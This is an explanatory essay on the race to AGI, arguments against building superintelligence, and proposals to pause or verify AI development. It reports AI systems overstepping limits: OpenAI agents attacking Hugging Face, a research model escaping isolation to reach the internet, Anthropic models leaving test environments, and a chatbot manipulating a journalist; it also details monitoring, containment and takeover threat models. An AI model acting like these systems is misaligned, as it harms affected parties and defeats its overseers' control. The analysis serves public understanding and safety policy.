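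In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. Threats of sabotage are therefore likely anyway, and governments would do better to make them stable than to ignore them. That is a good reason to open hotlines and agree on warning signs, but it doesn't show that the threats would work. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research.

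Deterrence also requires each side to know how close the other is, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge raises risk. A side that sees its rival close behind may skimp on safety to stay ahead. The model leaves out sabotage and agreements, either of which could make the same knowledge useful. Whether transparency helps therefore depends on whether governments can respond to it in a better way than by speeding up.

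### Is China racing to AGI?

The Chinese government and some Chinese AI companies seem to want somewhat different things. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that DeepSeek, Alibaba and some other companies talk about achieving AGI, but that policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, widespread adoption and AI in the physical world, such as robots. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials as focused on AI that the state can monitor and steer throughout the economy.

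Resources partly explain this. Chan's testimony, published by Brookings as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, while Chinese companies have less access to computing power and capital. A country that can't win on computing power has good reason to compete in other ways, though its priorities might change if chips became plentiful.

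Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if fear of China discourages regulation.

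The evidence on the other side is mostly about companies. Lin (2026) reports in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* that leading Chinese AI firms want to overtake the United States, whatever it takes, and that Chinese developers dismiss American alarm as hypocrisy. Alibaba's chief executive has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist treats self-improving AI as an obvious idea. Chinese companies give jacquesthibs the impression that they take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may be pursuing a powerful technology without expecting the dangers that worry their American rivals.

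The Chinese government's attitude to those dangers is mixed. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, says that Beijing rejected September's American warnings as "fearmongering" and worries more that people will use AI to tear society apart. But *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Straits Times report from that month, says that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs notes, the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

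On this evidence, several Chinese companies are racing to AGI, but the government is not clearly racing to superintelligence. Thompson's acquaintances are therefore too confident that China would refuse to slow down. But China's intentions are only part of the problem, because a country three to six months behind could build a dangerous system soon after the leader even if it never meant to race. American policy can also change those intentions. If Washington acts as though superintelligence will decide who rules the world, Beijing has more reason to believe it.

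### What did Anthropic's entry do?

Anthropic is a test case for the argument for joining the race, because its founders left OpenAI to develop AI more carefully. Its influence on safety standards is fairly clear. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks in December 2023 and May 2024. California later required large developers to have such a framework. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because governments were also asking companies for safety policies in 2023.

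Being at the frontier also makes rivals more likely to listen to the company. When Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026, Altman and Musk agreed with him. The Straits Times column calls this agreement rare, but it also calls the slogan "pace the frontier" hollow. When activists asked for a pause in 2023, the companies carried on. A leading competitor gives something up by issuing a warning, so rivals have more reason to take the warning seriously.

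The evidence that Anthropic sped up the race is less direct but substantial. Amodei admits that leading the field also accelerates it. METR estimates that Anthropic's own progress has sped up. Anthropic's competitors have to respond or lose customers. Nobody knows how fast they would have moved without Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google had plenty of reasons to compete with each other. Anthropic's founding also took safety-minded people out of OpenAI, which may have made OpenAI less careful.

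Anthropic has probably both improved safety practices at other AI companies and added to the pressure to hurry. The standards it helped to spread mostly require companies to test their models and publish what they find. Under competition, it gave up a much more demanding commitment, its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. So the improvement is clearest where safety requires fairly little sacrifice, while the pressure to hurry affects everything the companies do. This record is a weak argument for founding another careful AI company now. The new company could copy existing safety frameworks, so rivals would learn less from its example than they did from Anthropic's, and it would add another competitor to a crowded field.

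Whether Anthropic should leave is a separate question. Suppose entry in the first illustration had added 6 points to the rival's risk, raising the total risk from 20 to 21.2 percent. Staying out would then have been better. But if leaving now removed only 2 of those points, the rival would continue alone at 24 percent risk, so the careful company should stay. Every company in the race could reason this way, and then none would leave. The reasoning also works only for a company that is still more careful than its rivals, which Anthropic has had a harder time showing since it gave up its promise to pause alone.

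## What is the case against pursuing AGI?

Critics of AGI think developers should not aim for it at all, though a careful company may have good reason to stay in the race if somebody is going to build it anyway. The critics disagree about why developers should not pursue AGI, and often about which system they mean, so an answer to one objection may not answer the others.

| Objection | What it opposes | What it would allow |
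|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would kill everyone | Superintelligence that developers build with anything like today's methods | Today's AI systems |
| Tools are enough | Systems that are highly capable, general and able to act alone | Narrow AI, and general AI that only answers questions |
| AGI is a poor research goal | The aim of building AGI, even safe AGI | Research with specific goals |
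| AI is a normal technology | Treating AGI as a turning point | Most AI, under ordinary regulation |
| Nobody agreed to the risk | Any system that endangers everyone without public approval | The same system with approval |

### Would superintelligence kill everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make the most extreme case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, every human will die. They avoid the term "AGI" because of "how much people disagree about what it means" (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. The argument has five steps.

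The argument starts from the claim that a superintelligence would pursue goals. It wouldn't need feelings to do so. The chess program Stockfish has none, but it keeps finding moves that lead towards a win, whatever its opponent does. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, difficult projects must work in a similar way, because it has to keep going when its plans fail. OpenAI's o1 model did this on a small scale in a hacking test. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the programmers had failed to start one of the servers, so o1 found an open port and started the server itself. A system could finish a task without having lasting aims for the world, and it might understand a great deal without pursuing anything. But companies are deliberately building agents that work alone for as long as possible, so the claim probably holds for the systems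 they are likely to produce.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the goals would be the wrong ones. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. *IABIED Book Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from 2022. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game but always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still went to the end and rarely got it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured people who sought energy-rich food but produced people who like sweetness enough to invent sucralose, a sweetener without calories.

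Critics have good answers to the comparison between evolution and training. Evolution could change only genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network. Models also learn from human writing, so they tend to misbehave in human ways. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, points out that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a journalist's marriage, it acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, not an alien. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that far more of an AI's possible goals would be fatal to humans than safe. *IABIED Book Review* notes that the same kind of counting would show that large neural networks can't learn anything useful, since most settings that fit the training data fail on new data. Networks learn anyway because training does not pick settings at random.

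Evidence from real models supports both sides. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic describes automated audits in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models from late 2025 did much better than those from May, and one serious kind of misbehaviour fell almost to zero after fairly simple changes to training. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that the agents did not try to manipulate people but broke other limits, against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them. Their training had worked in one respect but failed to carry over to others. Yudkowsky and Soares predict roughly this kind of failure, but in a much more severe form.

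A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be fatal, in their view, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. People destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, not because they hate orangutans. Some critics suggest that a superintelligence would keep humans as trading partners. MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. A better objection is that a system with even a slight concern for people could spare them while barely compromising its other aims. That might prevent extinction, but humans would still have lost control of their future.

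MIRI also expects humans to lose any conflict with a superintelligence. It imagines one as equivalent, at minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work 10,000 times as fast as people, so that each does nearly 200 years of thinking a week. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. New weapons need experiments, biology labs can tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors can read whatever a suspect system writes. Billions of other AI agents might also resist a takeover, though that looks less likely since July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack. But a system only moderately better than people could easily fail, so a human defeat is less certain than MIRI supposes.

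The remaining step in the argument is that developers can't learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will get only one chance to align a system that could take over, just as engineers usually can't repair a space probe after launch. Collier objects that this requires a sudden jump in ability, which the book hardly defends. If AI improves gradually, developers can study each generation before they build the next. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on a jump, and he has a point. Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could take over, and tests on weaker systems provide only indirect evidence about it. But indirect evidence can still be useful, as it is when engineers test space probes on Earth.

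Leike's plan depends on gradual progress. He wants to build an AI that is only as good as people at alignment research, so that people can still check its work. That AI would then figure out how to align something smarter. A reader of his post objected that many copies of one model would make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. Leike calls the alignment of superhuman models an unsolved problem.

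The book also assumes that the world will hardly react. In its story of a takeover, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus found this implausible, and events have mostly proved him right. By November 2026, when AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI had twice paused some of its training, METR had investigated the company's agents from the inside, and European regulators had the power to inspect models. The reaction was late and incomplete, but much stronger than in the story.

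To be more than 90 percent sure of extinction by this route, a person has to be about 98 percent sure of each of the five steps, given the ones before it. If each step is 90 percent likely, the chance of extinction by this route is 59 percent, and if each is 80 percent likely, it is 33 percent. The replies make 98 percent confidence in each step unreasonable, but they do not make the risk small. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Seven percent would still be a very large chance of permanent disaster. One can therefore reject the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares and still agree that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods.

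Their argument also covers some systems below superintelligence. They think even AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would defeat people, because it could copy itself and work around the clock. This would apply to Amodei's "country of geniuses", but is much less convincing for software that matches a median professional at desk work.

### Are tools enough?

Someone who wants AI to cure diseases may not need it to run a company. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, therefore wants to separate understanding from action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of his nonprofit, Bengio compares this AI to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

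*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Software first rewrites the training text to record who claimed what. For example, "the earth is flat" might become "a forum user wrote in 2019 that the earth is flat", so that the model learns to explain the claim instead of imitating it. The model then learns to estimate Q(y | x), the probability that statement y is true given the information x. Training rewards the model for fitting the evidence, never for the effects of its answers. A chatbot can learn to flatter people because flattery earns approval, but a Scientist AI would get no reward for it.

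The predictor could also act as a guardrail for other AI. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. In Bengio's design, the predictor would estimate the odds of harm with and without the patch, and ordinary code would block the patch if installing it multiplied those odds by more than a set limit. Suppose the limit is two. A patch that raises the chance of an outage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 multiplies the odds by about ten, so the guardrail would block it.

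A secretly dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training favours them. They prove that the chance of producing one is small if their assumptions about training and this rarity are correct. They also state what the rewriting software must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it. Scientist AI is therefore a promising design that developers can't yet use in place of a frontier model.

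Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He wants developers to build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. Self-driving cars and programs that predict protein shapes both count because they are narrow, though both are very capable and the cars also act by themselves. A brilliant general adviser could also be a tool if it only gave advice.

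It takes very little work to turn an adviser into an agent. Someone could write a short program that lists possible actions, queries the adviser about which is most likely to make money, carries out that action and repeats the process. Scientist AI has the same weakness, because a system that can estimate whether an action will cause harm can also estimate whether it will succeed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not stop people from using the predictor inside an agent, and they leave deliberate misuse out of their argument. An honest predictor could also give people much of the power that Nielsen considers the main danger of superintelligence. For example, a terrorist could use it to find out which virus would spread fastest.

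Agents also tend to beat tools in the market. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents save customers from having to act on advice themselves, and that they can become more capable by learning from the results of their actions. Bengio himself told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". A company that sold only tools would therefore lose business to its rivals, so tools could replace general agents only if governments restricted the agents. The guardrail has better commercial prospects because companies could sell it with their agents, but the agents would still exist.

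Science might lose fairly little if developers built AI tools instead of AGI. Bengio and colleagues argue that probability estimates are enough to generate hypotheses and design experiments, which humans could then carry out. In Charles Jones's model, medical advances were the strongest justification for taking risks, and they are also among the benefits that tools could most plausibly deliver. The loss in economic growth could be larger, because automating most jobs requires systems that do the work. Bengio does not oppose every form of superintelligence, and one use he proposes for Scientist AI is helping researchers build smarter systems more safely.

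### Is AGI a bad goal for research?

Some researchers would object to AGI even if it were perfectly safe. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that a single grand goal makes research worse, and describes six "traps":

- People use one word for different aims and think they agree.
- Vague claims about intelligence are hard to test.
- Researchers treat political choices about AI as purely technical ones.
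- Incentives and luck decide which goals win, whatever their merit.
- Developers put off hard decisions about what a system is for by calling it general.
- Communities and experts outside the field have little say.

The paper recommends many specific scientific, engineering and social goals, and suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings" if the field needs a unifying one. That unifying goal is at least as vague as AGI, and every AI company would say it already does this, so the specific goals are more useful.

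Pursuing one overriding goal can draw effort away from other work. Pachocki, for example, writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but that AI that improves AI and automated alignment research seem more urgent. A mathematician might have chosen differently. But OpenAI has used its models to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so the pursuit of general ability has hardly been bad for mathematics.

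Hanna and Bender, who think companies define AGI to suit their finances, also argue that the idea diverts attention and public money from present problems. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said people should not worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They say promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later rejected.

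Hanna and Bender are right that a promise about a future machine is a poor excuse for neglecting a problem that people can already reduce. Their argument is less convincing about private money, because without the pursuit of AGI, most investors in data centres would probably have looked for other profitable businesses rather than paid for social services. Public spending and political attention are easier to redirect, so diverting them is a more serious problem.

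### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AGI is important enough to race towards or to ban. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people found uses for them and reorganised their work. They expect AI's effects to lag well behind its abilities for the same reason. In a related essay, they argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability would bring sudden effects, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not help businesses or governments decide what to do next.

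If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country gains little by reaching AGI a few months before its rivals, because it still has to put the technology to use. They also argue that a ban would concentrate AI in a few hands and leave society less resilient. They prefer ordinary precautions, such as monitoring AI systems, limiting what they can access and regulating them industry by industry.

The September announcements of AGI fit this view well, because they changed no law or contract. So does the finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Writing code is only part of making software that people want, and AI has not sped up the other parts nearly as much.

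Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has held up less well. They expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's interests, so the prediction may still hold, but there is evidently more room to improve on trained humans' persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

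Narayanan and Kapoor's view is weakest on events inside AI companies. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but a developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as it works. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that this is already having an effect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before any customer had adopted them, and they got past the kind of restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The two could fairly answer that OpenAI applied those restrictions badly and that the attack did little damage. But slow adoption by customers does not show that developers can control the systems in their own laboratories.

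AGI may therefore be a useless milestone, even though others are useful. For example, governments would have good reason to act if an AI could do nearly all of a developer's research, whether or not anyone called it AGI.

### Who agreed to the risk?

Häggström's complaint about consent applies even for someone who finds all the arguments about danger inconclusive, because nobody can escape the risk by refusing to buy the companies' products.

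Polls suggest most Americans do not support the current pace of AI development. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither question was about AGI in particular or whether companies should stop. A person can be somewhat concerned about survival and still want AI to cure cancer. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want to slow it by a few months or by decades.

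Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A catastrophe would affect people in all these regions, so American opinion alone could not make it legitimate to take the risk.

Developers can reply that nobody voted on electricity, cars or the internet either. Some very useful inventions would have arrived late or never if their inventors had needed the public's permission. But governments require permission for some technologies whose failure could kill many people. A company can't open a nuclear power station or sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and voters have at least some indirect control over the regulator. This falls far short of asking everyone, but it gives an accountable body the power to refuse. California's AI law requires no such permission,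 and although the EU can keep a model off its market, it can't stop an American company from training one.

How much approval a developer needs should depend on what it is building. If software that matches an average accountant put accountants out of work, voters could respond by changing the tax system or electing a government that would help them, but no voters would be left to respond if a superintelligence killed everyone.

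## Could developers slow down or stop together?

A developer that thinks AGI is too dangerous can stop building it, but its rivals can carry on. Most proposals for a slowdown would therefore apply to several developers at once. They differ widely in what they would stop, and only some depend on a definition of AGI or superintelligence.

### From a six-month pause to a 60-day wait

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 50,000 people signed it in under two months. Signatories wanted the labs to spend the time writing shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The labs kept training, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same year. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it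 paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI first paused development over safety in August 2026.

GPT-4 was a usable benchmark for the signatories' pause, but they had no one to apply it. The pause would also have ended on a set date, whether or not anyone had made AI safer by then.

The institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence also drew over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. These conditions make more sense than a date, but the statement doesn't name anyone to decide when they are met.

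*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. People could keep using existing models. Owners of more than 16 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip in 2023), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so an unmonitored group of that size would need about five years to reach the cap. Because better methods could make the cap obsolete, the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

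The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for much less. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reports, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for the means to slow down later. The letter eventually had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison, including Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever. People who run leading companies rarely ask for tools to restrain those companies, though signing the letter did not commit anyone to using the tools.

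Amodei's November plan, the first from the head of a leading developer to include a number, would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a model with "significantly greater capabilities" before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, but he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

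Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants to go further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The draft treaty is one of his two models for a deal.

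| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it | Who would check | Does it need a definition of AGI or superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | A date | Nobody named | No |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | No fixed limit | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Yes, of superintelligence |
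| Draft treaty (2025) | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | No fixed limit | Agreement that development can proceed safely | Inspectors who track chips and their use | Not for the cap, but the research ban needs some idea of superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated | The tools they request would settle this | No |
| Amodei (November 2026) | Use of a much stronger model to improve its successors | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per model | A date, which an agency can move | Embedded evaluators and government | No, but it needs a measure of "significantly greater" |
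| Lifland (December 2026) | AI research and development | Probably many years, if China agrees | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely | Not settled | No, but it needs a test for "dangerous" |

Avoiding the word AGI still leaves some problems of definition. Under Amodei's plan, a company could improve its model in ten small steps and claim that none of them was significant. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through the full waiting period.

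### What companies have actually stopped

OpenAI has paused twice. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Eleven days later it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold even after that, while the company ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved.

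During those two weeks, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research environments, tested them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the new monitoring system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, a substantial cost for a company that lost $12.3 billion on its operations in a single quarter.

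The improvements soon proved insufficient. On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again until 1 October. This time it stopped training and evaluating its newest generation of models, and stopped running them with tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers kept running. The monitoring worked well, raising an alarm within 15 minutes that reached a human reviewer three minutes later. But the isolation failed, even though the training already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more alignment work.

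Before resuming, OpenAI moved frontier training into an offline environment and set its strongest models to look for ways out. They found several, including new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes later safeguards, including a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

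The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. They gave OpenAI time to fix specific containment faults, which is a good use for a short pause, but nobody could expect to solve alignment in that time. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and resume. 刘 reports that some people online asked what evidence outsiders could see that the work was complete. Others suspected that safety could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

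Anthropic has slowed down in other ways. After its models got out of test environments in three cases, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports. In November it delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

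Anthropic also promised not to use any frontier-advancing model for capabilities research during the model's first 14 days. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares the promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

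Government pressure has also restricted access to some models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures limited the use of finished models rather than the training of new ones, but they show that the US government can restrain a leading developer.

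### How much time would a waiting period gain?

Amodei's waiting period would add much less time for alignment work than the year or two he hopes for. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

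The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model. If a new model would make research r times as fast, a wait of w days sets progress back by

w × (1 − 1/r) days.

Suppose each model makes research one and a half times as fast as the one before. A 60-day wait before using each new model would then delay research by 20 days, or 120 days over six generations. On these assumptions, a full year's delay would require a wait of roughly six months for each model. Amodei's agency could impose that, but it would be a very different policy from the one he has proposed starting with.

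A waiting period may still be worth having because it gives testers time with each model before that model starts changing the next one. Lifland thinks even Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful practice, though he recommends a longer one.

### Could anyone check?

Outsiders mostly need access to check whether an American company is keeping its promises. Amodei wants each frontier developer to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee, and he calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. For example, an evaluator could read the logs to see whether staff had used a new model during its waiting period.

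It is hard to judge what a company's staff used a model for, because an engineer might ask it to repair software that both handles customers' requests and runs training experiments. A rule against all internal use would be easier to check than a rule against using the model for capabilities research, but it would also prevent the company from using its best model for safety work.

Inspectors from a rival country would get much less access, so international proposals rely on hardware. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

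A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only its secret key can produce. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This would expose a chip in the wrong country, unless someone had extracted its key and used it to fake the reply. The method cannot show what the chip is computing.

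To find out whether a data centre is secretly training a model, inspectors have to look inside it. They could require the operator to save copies of a model during training, then rerun randomly chosen stretches on their own machines to see whether the results match. If 5 percent of the data centre's work were secret training and inspectors checked 60 random samples, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding some of it.

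Random checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s would fit in an ordinary industrial building and use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. It could exceed the draft treaty's cap in about a month, but would need nearly eight years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high cap fairly reliably, but to enforce a low one they would have to find almost every chip, including those sold years ago and those China makes for itself.

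Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in August, is one of the hardest forms of training to verify from a distance. Inspectors could recognise pretraining from the traffic between chips, because thousands of them constantly exchange updates. But during reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which from outside looks a lot like serving customers.

Hardware checks also cannot detect better training methods. If a researcher found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, a chip register would not show it. The draft treaty addresses this by banning dangerous research, but the ban would restrict what scientists may study, and enforcing it would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Its drafters acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

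### Would rivals catch up?

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if American companies paused and Chinese ones didn't, Chinese models would catch up and eventually overtake American ones, so any risk of AI escaping control would come from China instead. If Chinese models are three to six months behind, as some estimates suggest, a rule that delayed American companies by four months could use up most or all of their lead.

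Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train some of their models on the answers of American models and could also steal American methods, so a slowdown would leave them less to copy. This is probably true while Chinese companies are behind, but the effect would shrink as they caught up, and some already do a good deal of original research.

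The other replies involve China directly. Amodei would restrict China's access to chips and American models while seeking agreement on safety, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. LawAI suggests that Washington ease its restrictions if China agrees to slow down. This would give Beijing a reason to negotiate, but if the deal collapsed, China would have more chips to race with.

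Whether a deal is necessary depends on how long alignment will take. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rarely mentions international coordination in his November essay. Lifland thinks making them that small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China will last. If he is right, the United States cannot solve the problem alone while staying ahead of China. He would still start with a pause at home. If negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

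A domestic slowdown could begin much sooner than an international one. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require one today with "essentially no further preparation". The employees who signed the July letter were right that the tools for an international slowdown are missing, but the US government already has enough access to American companies to try a waiting period.

### Would the largest companies write the rules?

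David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This means companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete. Karpf also doubts that the AI industry should police itself, but he thinks the problem is that a few companies with hardly any restraints are racing for market share. He wants regulation that changes their incentives.

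Parts of Amodei's plan could favour large companies. Anthropic can pay for audits and host resident evaluators more easily than a startup can. A limit on everyone's rate of progress would also tend to keep the leader in front. But a waiting period mostly delays the company with the strongest model and has little effect on companies still catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei also opposes using a federal law to stop states from regulating further and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

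The risk of capture is a reason to give the decisions to an agency the companies do not control and to exempt developers far from the frontier. It is a weaker argument for having no rules, because without them the same large companies would decide everything themselves.

### Would an agreement be legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, a court could see three rivals holding back products that customers want. Good intentions might not be a legal defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

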